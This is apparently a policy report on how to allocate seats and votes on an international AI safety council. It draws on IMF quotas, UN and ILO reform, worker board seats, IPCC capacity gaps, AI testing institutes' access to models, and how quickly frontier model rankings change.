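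Guaranteed seats on a shared AI safety body may be more likely to improve how members treat each other than to make them friends. American and Chinese members might still distrust each other's governments but become less willing to withhold a document or insult a colleague, because they would face consequences under the rules and from other members. The comparison with village councils has clear limits, since villagers can't leave their council's jurisdiction, and a low-caste council head doesn't control a rival army or compete for the same technology.

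### Workers on German company boards

German companies offer evidence on whether guaranteed seats deter investors. IZA, an economics research institute, describes the "hold-up" argument against worker representation. Suppose an owner can spend €100 million on a machine that will earn €120 million. Once the machine is in place, he can't easily move it, so workers with enough power might demand €30 million of the earnings in higher wages. That would leave him with €90 million, less than he spent, so he won't buy the machine if he expects this to happen. The opposing argument is that seats for workers improve the flow of information and make each side's promises more credible, which should encourage investment.

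An abrupt change in German law made it possible to test these arguments. Stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which oversees the managers. In August 1994 the government dropped this rule for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for older ones. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared corporations founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after. As a check, they made the same comparison for limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

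The seats had no effect on wages or workers' share of income, and they did not discourage investment. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that companies with worker seats had 40% to 50% more long-term capital. The published version concludes only that the seats, if anything, increase capital formation. In the 2019 version, Jäger and colleagues also found no clear effect on profits and suggested that regular contact between workers and owners might explain the extra investment.

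The research did not find the predicted conflict over money, but it did not measure trust. *Voice at Work*, by Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, comes closer to doing so. It examines a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Workers were no less likely to quit afterwards, and their reported job quality improved only slightly, if at all. Productivity rose a little. Representation seems to have helped workers and employers share information without making workers much happier.

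AI developers also fear hold-up. A company that gives a council access to an unreleased model can't take back what the members learn, and the members could use it to demand changes or delays. The German result suggests that giving outsiders a minority of seats need not lead to such demands. But owners stay in control when outsiders hold a third of the seats, and the result might not hold for a board with an outsider majority, which most plans for an AI regulator propose.

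Workers also differ from competitors because they lose their jobs if the company fails, while a competing developer could gain customers. The German evidence is therefore more useful for judging seats for public-interest groups or a company's own staff than whether Google can safely sit on a council that tests OpenAI's models.

### Fair procedure and good results

Survey experiments on international organisations come much closer to measuring trust. They measure perceived legitimacy, which is whether people think an organisation uses its authority appropriately. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. They randomly assigned respondents to receive different information about the UN Security Council, the UN's climate convention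 or the IMF, so differences in the answers could be traced to the information.

Some of the information described how the organisation makes decisions (procedure), and some described what those decisions achieve (performance). Within each, the researchers distinguished democratic, technocratic and fair qualities. On an AI council, a democratic procedure would give affected countries a say, a technocratic one would rely on expert testers, and a fair one would treat American and Chinese models alike. The council's results could also be fair, for instance if poorer countries received warnings about dangerous models too.

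Procedure and performance both affected legitimacy, as did all three kinds of quality. Dellmuth and colleagues concluded that concentrating on either procedure or performance alone would be a mistake. More of the qualities mattered for the IMF than for the Security Council, and the fewest mattered for the climate convention, so the pattern might differ again for an AI body. *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, a chapter in a 2023 book by Dellmuth and Tallberg, found that information about procedure and performance had larger effects than information about an organisation's powers and aims.

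Other experiments looked at specific kinds of participants. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer found that people regarded global environmental governance as more legitimate when civil society groups were involved. Tana Johnson found that organisations lost legitimacy if they gave major states such as the United States and Russia a special say, such as a veto. Guaranteeing seats to a region may therefore have the opposite effect on public opinion from giving a great power special privileges, even though a charter might describe both as reserved seats.

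People don't necessarily welcome their own country's dominance of international organisations. In *At What Cost?*, Brutger tested how Americans respond to information about their country's influence over these organisations and what it costs. Liberals disliked American dominance because they thought it made the organisations less fair. *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* reports widespread support in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States for maintaining or increasing the UN's authority over its members. But in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries and found that most Americans opposed a world government even when it was described as democratic.

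Officials and companies seem to put more weight on results. *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?* reports an experiment with 752 decision-makers in six countries, including politicians, civil servants, interest groups and regulated companies. They trusted agencies that performed well, and it made no difference whether the agency was national or European. This suggests that a well-designed board would not make them trust a regulator that performs badly. But the experiment did not vary who sat on the agency's board, so it can't show that representation is unimportant to them.

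The main weakness of these experiments is that they test how people respond to descriptions. An experiment can tell someone in one sentence that the IMF treats countries fairly, but a real AI council would have to convince people who also hear from its critics. Most respondents also know little about these organisations and have nothing to lose by their answers. A finance minister who needs an IMF loan, or a developer whose product is waiting for approval, would look at the voting rules much more closely.

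Results may also be harder to judge in AI than in lending or climate policy. If a council stops a dangerous model, the public sees only a delayed product and can't tell whether the danger was real. People might then judge the council more by what they can see, including who took part in the decision. After a serious accident, the council's failure would be obvious, and fair representation would probably do little to preserve public trust in it.

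### What carries over to states, companies and the public

The civil-war research supports including rival states, but mainly to keep them from organising against the council from outside. A Chinese seat on an American-backed council is unlikely to end either government's suspicion. Strict limits on what the council can do with a member's secrets might come closest to reassuring them. Applying the civil-war research to states is uncertain, because a rebel group that joins a government usually can't go back to running its own country, whereas a state that leaves an AI council can.

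For developers, the German evidence weakens the claim that any outside representation on a board will drive away investment. The council's founders could therefore give public-interest groups a minority of seats without much fear of losing investment. Competing developers would still need protection from each other, such as a rule that bars directors with ties to one company from seeing another's test results. Based on the experiment with decision-makers, companies are also likely to judge the council by the quality of its tests, which guaranteed seats alone can't improve.

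The most direct evidence comes from studies that asked members of the public for their views. These studies give some support to broad membership and fair procedures, and they count against special privileges for the strongest states. Offering the United States and China permanent seats or vetoes to persuade them to join could therefore reduce the council's legitimacy in the countries that get neither.

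## Whether members without models or testers can use their seats

A guaranteed seat gives a country a vote on AI tests but doesn't provide anyone who can judge whether the tests are any good. Critics call such a seat empty, arguing that a member without staff, computing power, access to the models and time to prepare can only follow the advice of members that have them.

In Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, a nuclear specialist who worked at the IAEA recalls senior officials from developing countries taking part in policy discussions there while their own countries had too few trained experts in the subjects. The writer expects the same on the UN's AI panel, because its members from poorer countries mostly built their careers elsewhere. The writer also notes that many small island states and smaller African countries were absent when the General Assembly voted on the panel's members. By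 the UN's count, 72 of the 193 member states neither voted nor abstained. The writer suggests that they were quietly dissatisfied, but some may have had too few diplomats to attend.

### One decision, from the agenda to the finding

Suppose Country D holds a regional seat on a council that tests new models, but has no testing office. The council has to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before its release.

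D can take a full part in setting the agenda. It knows which frauds are common among its citizens and which languages they speak, and it can ask the council to test for both. It cannot take part in the next step, when the developer hands over the model, because developers give unreleased models only to a few offices they trust to keep them secure.

D is also absent when those offices run the test. Much of the work comes before anyone runs the model. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network for models to attack. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in just over five hours, the first time the institute used it. A country that wanted to repeat this work would need a team that continuously builds new tests.

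D can take part again when the council interprets the result, if it sees the records. If the model failed a dangerous task in all 20 attempts, the testers might report that it lacks the ability. But a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about a 12% chance of failing 20 in a row. With 50 attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to about 0.5%. An adviser who knows some statistics could ask for the extra attempts without having any computers, but not if D receives only a summary that the model passed.

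In the last step the members draft the finding, and D needs people who can stay until the drafting is finished. In March 2023, governments met to approve the final report of the sixth assessment by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. The meeting overran by two days, and some delegates from developing countries had to leave before the end.

Reading the evidence takes far fewer people than producing it. If the council examined 24 models a year and each file took two people two weeks to study, D would need 96 weeks of work, or about two full-time analysts, which most governments could afford. D can therefore make limited use of its seat, as long as the council shares its records and D can pay for the analysts.

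### Access before release

The United States has the widest access to unreleased models. In May 2026 its testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the agreements they already had. Tom's Hardware reports that the office had completed more than 40 assessments by then and that the companies take part voluntarily. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains that the companies may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers measure abilities that a model's refusals would otherwise hide.

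Britain's AI testing institute is one of the strongest, but it can't compel a company to share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says its access depends on the companies' goodwill. The institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, when Germany's cybersecurity agency had only held talks with the company, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. In September, Anthropic left the institute out of the tests of Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). A second refusal followed within the month, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) adds that OpenAI might do the same.

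Access also depended on the US government. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites reports in October that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. Britain's staff and budget had not changed in those weeks, so the capacity to test models doesn't by itself secure access to them.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had more trouble getting access. Anthropic proposed giving it access to Mythos in late May. In June a US export order shut the agency out, although some early users, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, but Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*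 (2026) reports that the agency would not receive version 5.1. The EU has a legal route that Britain lacks, because its AI Office gained powers to inspect general-purpose models in August 2026.

Judging by these cases, a poor country could not get access to developers' models by hiring good testers and waiting for an invitation. A seat on a shared AI safety body could provide that access if the body's charter obliged developers to open their models to its own staff. A member with no testing office would then share in access that even Britain has struggled to keep.

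### Staff and budgets

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (October 2024), from the Washington research organisation CSIS, compares the institutes' resources, though its figures are already old. It put most established institutes at 20 to 30 staff and around $10 million a year, while Britain had about $65 million a year. The EU expected its AI safety unit to have about 50 staff, and Canada had pledged about $36 million in total. Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up institutes.

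The gap in staff has probably widened since. By 2026 the British institute's homepage listed more than 100 technical staff, according to veda.ng, a personal website. Further budget comparisons are difficult because the offices do different jobs. The EU's office enforces a law, for example, while most others only do research, testing and guidance.

### Joint tests by the international network

The network of government testing offices has published three joint exercises. They let smaller members contribute without building everything themselves, and they leave a record of who did what. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the reports and recorded the role of all ten members:

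| Members | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises led, wholly or in part | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| United States, Japan | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France, South Korea, EU | 2 each | 0 | 1 each |
| Canada, Kenya | 2 each | 0 | 0 |

In the second exercise, in February 2025, Singapore tested two models in ten languages on its own platform. Kenya checked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, in July 2025, the network tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* credits Kenya and France with adding new tasks and tools. Kenya's ten tasks covered fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added dangers familiar in Kenya to a shared test. But Singapore ran those tasks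 and supplied the scoring instructions.

The smaller members' language skills mattered a great deal. The organisers used two other AI models to judge whether the agents had behaved safely, and compared their verdicts with those of human reviewers. One model disagreed with the reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. Adan and colleagues report that disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Without Kenyan reviewers, the network would have been less likely to notice that its Kiswahili scores were unreliable.

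Poverty doesn't explain the whole division of labour, because Canada has no recorded model runs either. The reports may also omit some of the work, or members may have agreed to specialise. Still, a country that writes tasks for someone else's platform can't repeat the test on next year's models without the owner's permission. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to repeat the test.

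### Developing countries on the climate panel

The IPCC has tried for much longer to include countries with little research capacity. Governments elect the 34-member Bureau that oversees its work, under rules that reserve places for each region. Its working groups have co-chairs from both developed and developing countries.

The share of authors chosen from developing countries and countries in transition from communism has also grown. It was 37% for the fifth assessment and 44% for the sixth, by the IPCC's count, and is about half for the seventh, which is now under way. But the places have gone to a limited set of countries. Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar found in 2011 that nearly half the world's countries had never supplied an author.

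Including members from more countries may also bring in fewer new ideas than expected. Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, traced the careers of the people who wrote about cutting emissions for the IPCC's fifth assessment. British and American institutions had trained a large share of them, and a small number regularly wrote papers together. Corbera and colleagues therefore doubted that choosing authors from more countries would necessarily widen the range of views.

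Leading a chapter or working group also takes support staff. For the fifth assessment, the offices that organised the three working groups were in Switzerland, the United States and Germany, although each group also had a co-chair from a developing country. The offices were more widely spread for the sixth assessment, with some in Durban and Ahmedabad as well as in Europe.

The IPCC's list of authors is easier to rebalance than the literature they assess, because they review published research and do not carry out their own for the report. The IPCC's 2022 chapter on Africa reported that research on the continent received only 3.8% of the world's funding for climate research between 1990 and 2019. Of the money for research on Africa, 78% went to institutions in Europe and North America and 14.5% to African institutions. An African author could point out that research was missing, but could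 not assess studies that had never been funded.

An AI council would face a similar problem, since it can discuss only the tests that somebody has run. Its members would be worse off in one respect, because a scientist in Nairobi can read a published climate study and challenge its method but may never see the records of a confidential test on an unreleased model.

### Paying to attend food standards meetings

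The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards for two UN agencies, the FAO and the WHO. Every member has a vote, so no country needs a reserved seat. But the committees meet in many places, and poorer countries often couldn't afford to send anyone. From 2004 to 2015, an FAO and WHO trust fund paid for their delegates' travel.

Attendance can decide a close vote. In 2012 the Commission voted 69 to 67 to approve limits for residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes livestock leaner. The vote would have been tied if two more delegates had attended and voted against the limits.

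Evaluations found that the fund had increased attendance, but that many countries still lacked the means to influence the standards. Delegates could contribute little if no committee at home had agreed a position or no laboratory had measured what was in local food. The fund did support some of this work, including a project to measure mould toxins in sorghum in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan. Its successor, which began in 2016, moved most of the money from travel to multi-year projects to strengthen national food standards work.

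Travel money would probably achieve even less on an AI council, because nobody can buy an unreleased model and test it, as a modest laboratory can do with sorghum from a market.

### Whether a seat gives countries a reason to build capacity

Defenders of guaranteed seats reply that the seat should come first, because it gives a country's AI testers a purpose. They argue that a finance minister has little reason to pay for testers if the country has no say in what they test.

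Kenya's experience offers some support. The network admitted Kenya before its government had said whether it would create an institute. By July 2025, Kenya had moved from checking models' answers to designing tasks. Adan and colleagues describe its institute as having a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing power on the public record. This is only one case, and Kenya may have planned to build an institute anyway. But if the network had first required proof of technical capacity, as CSIS suggested it might for new members, Kenya could have been excluded while other members wrote the tests.

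CSIS also proposed that members' influence should eventually match the time, money and expertise they contribute. This would reward governments for investing, but a country that starts with nothing would have the least say over the help it needs. The Codex fund suggests it would be better for the body to give the country a seat first and then pay for several years of work in that country, rather than expect the seat alone to produce results.

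The reply is weakest for computing power and model access. A government that wins a seat can hire two analysts in response, but it can't make an American company hand over a model or make the US government allow it.

### What each remedy changes

The remedies act on different steps of a decision:

| Remedy | What improves | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Travel money | Presence at drafting and voting | Members still can't check the tests |
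| Shared technical staff | Interpretation and drafting | Developers still control access |
| Pooled regional seat | Cost of preparation for each country | Neighbours may still disagree |
| Guaranteed access to findings | Ability to question results | Other members still choose the tests |
| A test for each member to lead | Control over the agenda and scoring | The member still needs staff and computing power |

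Shared technical staff would probably be the most cost-effective way to help members without models or testers use their seats. They would work for the council, answer questions from any member and run extra tests on request. They would need protection from the large members, which might otherwise pay for most of the posts and choose who fills them.

A pooled regional seat spreads the cost further. If ten countries shared the two analysts that D needs, each would pay for a fifth of one analyst. The analysts should stay when the seat passes from one country to the next, because with two-year terms each country would hold it only once in 20 years. But countries that pool a seat may have to share a vote even when they disagree. At the IMF, two directors represented some 45 sub-Saharan African countries until the region gained a third seat in 2024, and directors can't split the votes of the countries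 they represent. On an AI council, a country that hosts large data centres might have to share one vote with a country in its region that is worried about their use of water.

Guaranteeing access to findings takes few resources, but it conflicts with the secrecy that makes developers and rival states willing to submit models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a compromise that Canada's institute has proposed, under which evaluators would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous details, such as the questions used to probe a model's knowledge of biological weapons. A council could go further by letting members' security-cleared analysts read the full records in a secure room, where they could check the number of attempts and the scoring without taking copies home.

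Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint test to have direct access to the model and to lead the work on at least one kind of harm, including how to score it. They also want members to be free to publish separately and keep using the datasets they helped build. Kenya could then decide what counts as a successful fraud in Kiswahili and repeat the test on later models. This arrangement would be quite practical for models that are already public. For unreleased models, most countries would have to work through the council's own staff, because few developers would agree to give ten or more governments separate copies.

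## Whether fixed shares can be changed when the facts change

A country's or company's standing can rise quickly, as Kenya's did in the network of testing offices, or decline. If a charter fixes their seats and votes, those shares stay the same until the members amend it. Critics of quotas argue that members seldom do so, even when the reasons for the original shares clearly no longer apply.

When fixed shares don't change with the facts, it is usually because the members whose shares would shrink have to agree. Suppose Country A receives 30% of the votes on a council because it has 30% of the world's computing power, and the charter requires 75% of the votes for any amendment. Fifteen years later, A has 15% of the computing power. The other members want to halve its votes, but they have 70% between them, so A can keep its share by voting no.

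A may still give way if the others offer it something, or if it fears they will set up a council without it. The members can also create extra seats, as the IAEA did for China, but that does not remove an existing veto.

### The IMF's formula and the American veto

The IMF has a better claim than most organisations to base its votes on facts. Each member has a quota, which largely determines how much it pays in, how much it can borrow and how many votes it has. A formula estimates how large each quota should be. Pogled.info's *Прагът от 15 процента*, a Bulgarian commentary on IMF reform, gives the weights of its four parts, and Forethought explains what they measure:

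| Part of the formula | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 50% | Size of the economy, 60% at market exchange rates and 40% adjusted for differences in prices |
| Openness | 30% | Yearly payments to and receipts from other countries |
| Variability | 15% | How much receipts and flows of capital fluctuate |
| Reserves | 5% | Holdings of foreign currency and gold |

The IMF raises each country's result to the power of 0.95 and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This slightly favours small members, since a country 100 times as large as another on every measure gets only about 79 times the share. The weight on openness helps small trading countries much more. A country with 0.8% of the world total for GDP, 2.5% for openness, 2% for variability and 0.2% for reserves would get about 1.5% before these adjustments, nearly twice its share of GDP.

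The IMF's quota formula only guides negotiations. Changing quotas requires 85% of the votes, and no member's quota can change without its consent. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so it can block a change alone. Forethought notes that no other country can, although the EU's 27 members could do so together with about a quarter of the votes.

Whether the facts still justify the American share depends on how output is measured. Pogled.info argues that the United States would lose its veto if quotas followed economic weight, because after adjusting for prices it has 14.8% of world output and China has 19.6%. But the United States has about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, and roughly 21% under the formula's mixture of the two measures. China has a stronger complaint, because it has about 6% of the votes and at least a sixth of world output by either measure.

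In December 2010, IMF members agreed to double the quotas and shift more than six percentage points of quota share to under-represented countries. The US government supported the reform, but Congress took five years to approve it. The accompanying amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF. China's quota share rose from 4% to 6.4%, while the US voting share fell by only about a quarter of a point, so the United States kept its veto. Some members apparently took even longer to accept their quota increases. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) gave members more time to do so, almost 15 years after the deal.

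During the delay, China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in the same month that the IMF reform took effect. Frustration with the IMF was only one of China's reasons. China has about 26% of the votes in the new bank, and the most important decisions need 75%, so it has a veto like the one the United States has at the IMF. A country that leaves a body because a share is out of date may set a share in a new body that also becomes outdated.

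### A proportional increase that still needed Congress

The next increase should have been easier to agree on, because no member's share would shrink. In December 2023, the IMF announced that its governors had approved a 50% rise in quotas, worth about $320 billion (IMF, 2023). Every member's quota would grow in the same proportion. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out that this leaves voting shares unchanged and the American veto intact. Members had put off the argument over who should have a larger share so that they could agree on the money.

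Even so, the increase can't take effect until members with 85% of the quotas have consented. The IMF's *Status of Consents* lists 42 consenting members with 36.65% of the quotas in October 2024. A year later there were 132 with 72.78%, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*. By 29 April 2026, 149 members with 76.66% had consented, as Infobae's *BCRP busca elevar a más de USD 2.700 millones el aporte* (2026) reports. The United States has just over 17% of the quotas, so the other members can't reach 85% without it.

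The IMF has repeatedly postponed the deadline, most recently to 15 November 2026. In April its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase that year, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). But the US Treasury was still working to secure that approval in mid-October, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted any later shift in shares to follow a new formula. China's central bank governor called for a revised formula that month too, but the two governments are unlikely to want the same one.

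The delay doesn't necessarily reflect opposition. Peru voted for the increase in 2023, but almost three years later its central bank was still asking its congress for the law Peru needed to consent. If an AI council sent every change of shares to national parliaments, it would face similar delays even when all its governments agreed.

### The Security Council and the International Labour Organization

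UN members have enlarged the Security Council only once. To amend the UN Charter, two-thirds of them must ratify the change, including all five permanent members of the Council. In 1963, when the UN had more than twice as many members as at its founding, the General Assembly voted to raise the number of elected seats on the Council from six to ten. France and the Soviet Union voted against the change, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four had ratified it by August 1965. They kept their seats and vetoes, and probably didn't want to offend the newly independent countries that stood to gain.

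The UN has gained about 80 members since then without enlarging the Security Council again. The amendment rule can't be the whole explanation, because the UN enlarged its Economic and Social Council twice under the same rule, from 18 members to 27 in 1965 and to 54 in 1973. The Economic and Social Council has no vetoes and can't impose sanctions, so the strongest states had less to protect. Founders of an AI body could therefore expect an advisory panel's membership to be easier to change than the membership of a council with power over the release of models.

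The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, reserves ten of the 28 government seats on its Governing Body for the states "of chief industrial importance". The Governing Body decides which states qualify, after an impartial committee has considered the question. India complained about being left out of the original group and won a place in 1922. Belgium and Canada were also on the 1922 list but are not among today's ten, which include Brazil and China. Reserving seats for a category of states has allowed some of the holders to change, which the Security Council's list of named states does not allow.

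Abolishing the category has proved much harder. In 1986 the ILO's members adopted an amendment that would fill all the government seats by election within regions. Two-thirds of the members must ratify it, including at least five of the ten states that hold the special seats, so any six of those ten can block it. Well over a hundred states have ratified the amendment, but by 2024 only two of the ten, India and Italy, had done so. The other eight could keep their seats simply by not ratifying it.

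### Categories that exclude people in Bosnia and Lebanon

A fixed share can also exclude people who don't fit any of its categories. Bosnia's 1995 peace agreement reserved the presidency and the upper house of parliament for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, so Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for either. In 2007 the election commission confirmed to Finci in writing that he was ineligible because of his Jewish origin.

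The two men took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in their favour in December 2009. The judges accepted that the rule had helped restore peace, since the three groups had fought the war and might not have stopped without the guarantee. But they found the continued exclusion disproportionate, because Bosnia had changed a great deal since 1995 and power can be shared without completely excluding everyone else.

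More than fifteen years later, Bosnia still had not changed the rule. An amendment to admit people like Sejdić and Finci has to pass both houses of parliament, and they have no representatives in the upper house because only Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs can sit there.

A fixed share can even discourage a government from collecting the facts, as in Lebanon. A 1932 census by the French authorities found a narrow Christian majority. After independence in 1943, the country's leaders gave Christians six parliamentary seats for every five held by Muslims, and reserved the presidency for a Maronite Christian. By most estimates Muslims later became the majority, but no government has held another census, partly because the results would have reopened the argument about seats.

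Lebanon changed its ratio of Christian to Muslim seats in parliament only after civil war broke out in 1975. The Taif agreement of 1989 divided the seats equally, a political compromise that was not based on a new census. The agreement also moved some of the president's powers to the cabinet. It set the goal of abolishing the religious division of offices but gave no deadline, and the division remains.

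A charter for AI could exclude developers the way Bosnia's constitution excludes some citizens. If it reserved seats for an American developer, a Chinese developer and an open-model developer, a Canadian company that kept its models closed could never hold one, however capable it became. Lebanon's experience suggests that if a council allocated votes by computing power, a country that expected its share to fall would have a reason to withhold its figures. Computing power would also be much easier to hide than a population.

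### How quickly an AI quota would age

The answer depends heavily on whether seats belong to models, companies or countries. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into an index of AI models' capabilities. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, seventeen models took the lead, holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

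Most of these changes would make no difference to a council, because a company often overtook its own earlier model. Epoch AI's list of models implies that first place passed from one company to another eight to ten times in those 28 months, always between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A single seat for the leading developer would have changed hands about every three months, while a rule giving each of these three companies a seat would not have needed changing.

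The pace has not slowed since. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists newer flagship models that OpenAI and Google released within nine days of Fable 5.2.

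Places further down the list are harder to assign. Meta's best model was about 12 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index in April 2025, but only about three points behind a year later. A council that fixed its membership in spring 2025 might therefore have left Meta out. In June 2026 the best models from two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, were little more than a point apart. The range of uncertainty around each score was about ten points, so chance could have decided the last seat if it had depended on that comparison.

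The choice of test can also affect which company gets a seat. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that OpenAI's model led the overall index and the mathematics tests, but an Anthropic model was three points ahead in software engineering. A council worried about cyberattacks might reasonably use the software engineering score and seat Anthropic instead of OpenAI.

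The ranking of countries has changed much less. In a comparison that runs to late 2025, Epoch AI found that American developers had built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. A seat reserved for the leading country would therefore have stayed with the United States. But if a charter had given a seat to every country within 12 months of the lead, China would have lost its seat for a time in 2024 and then regained it.

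Computing power is also concentrated in the same two countries, but estimates of their shares differ. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of global AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. For the largest supercomputers, the UN panel estimates China's share at 15%. If a 40-seat council allocated seats by computing power, China would get two more seats under the UN panel's estimate.

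A special category for frontier developers would also become outdated, because the abilities that justify it soon appear in models that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that open models were four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, the researchers took the best open model and measured the time since the most recent date when no closed model was clearly better. With a stricter comparison of the scores, the estimated gap is six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't release all their best models. Still, a council that seated only closed-model developers in January could expect some of the same dangers to come from other companies before the end of the year.

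### Who can block each remedy

Founders can write rules that change shares without asking the holders each time. These rules differ mainly in what happens when the members do nothing:

| Rule | If the members do nothing | Who can keep the old share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | The share continues | Any holders whose consent the charter requires |
| Expiry date | The share ends | A majority large enough to renew it |
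| Automatic recalculation | New figures change the share | Members able to suspend the formula or withhold the data |
| Rotation | The seat passes to the next member | Members able to amend the schedule |
| Review that takes effect unless stopped | The reviewers' proposal applies | A majority large enough to reject it |

Expiry dates have a mixed record. Intelsat's founders used one to reduce the American share within a decade. India's constitution of 1950 reserved seats in parliament for the scheduled castes and tribes for ten years, but parliament has extended the reservation seven times, most recently until 2030. That last time, it did not renew the two seats for Anglo-Indians, a small community of mixed descent. An expiry date therefore works best against groups with few allies. On an AI council, the other members would probably renew the share of a power that threatened to leave.

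The 1920 census showed that rural states were due to lose seats in the US House of Representatives, and Congress didn't pass a new distribution for the rest of the decade. In 1929 it made recalculation automatic, and 21 states lost seats after the next census. The EU similarly updates the population figures for its double-majority voting rule every year. However, replacing negotiated weights with that rule took a new treaty, and Poland, which stood to lose influence, won the right to invoke the old rules until 2017.

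Holders can also suspend a rule that adjusts their shares automatically. In 1976 India suspended the recalculation of each state's parliamentary seats, partly to avoid penalising states that had slowed their population growth. In 2001 it extended the suspension by another 25 years.

Rotation needs no data, but like a permanent seat, it doesn't adjust when the facts change. If six developers took turns in three seats, a company could be off the council in the year it released its most dangerous model. The European Central Bank has reduced this problem by rotating votes instead of seats. The central bank governors of the five largest euro economies share four votes and the other governors share 11, so every governor is sometimes without a vote but can still attend and speak. The bank also updates the ranking that determines the group of five, so this rotation does respond to changes in the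 facts.

Shipping provides the best example of a change that takes effect unless members stop it. Several amendments to a 1960 treaty on safety at sea never took effect because too few governments formally accepted them. Under the replacement treaty of 1974, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half the world's merchant shipping, object. Governments did not extend this method to the council of the International Maritime Organization, which oversees the treaty, so adding seats to the council still requires explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the members.

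Holders of reserved seats would be much less able to block changes if a reviewer's proposal took effect unless two-thirds of the council rejected it. On an AI council with 30 members, blocking the proposal would take 20 votes, while 11 would be enough to block an amendment that needed two-thirds approval. The reviewers' independence would then be very important, because they would have most of the power that the holders had lost.

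### Whether a share that can be withdrawn reassures anyone

Defenders of fixed shares object that all these remedies defeat the purpose of a guarantee. A country that fears its rivals wants to know that they can't remove it later, and a seat that depends on next year's figures may give it little assurance of that.

The earlier example of Country B shows when this objection is right. With a seat, joining the council was worth 4 units a year to B. Without one, B expected to lose 15 units because a majority might pass its test results to its rivals. Suppose a review after the first year could remove B's seat. B could leave if that happened, but the council would still have the first year's results. Over two years, joining would be worth 8 units if B kept its seat and minus 11 if B lost it. B should stay out if it thinks the chance of losing the seat is more than about 42%.

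Most of that danger comes from the results B has already handed over, not from its lost votes. If the charter required the council to destroy a member's records as soon as that member lost its seat, and B trusted the council to do so, joining would be worth at least the 4 units from the first year, whatever the review decided. The protection would be incomplete, because a rival's testers would remember what they had seen. But a charter can permanently protect secrets and still allow the number of votes to change.

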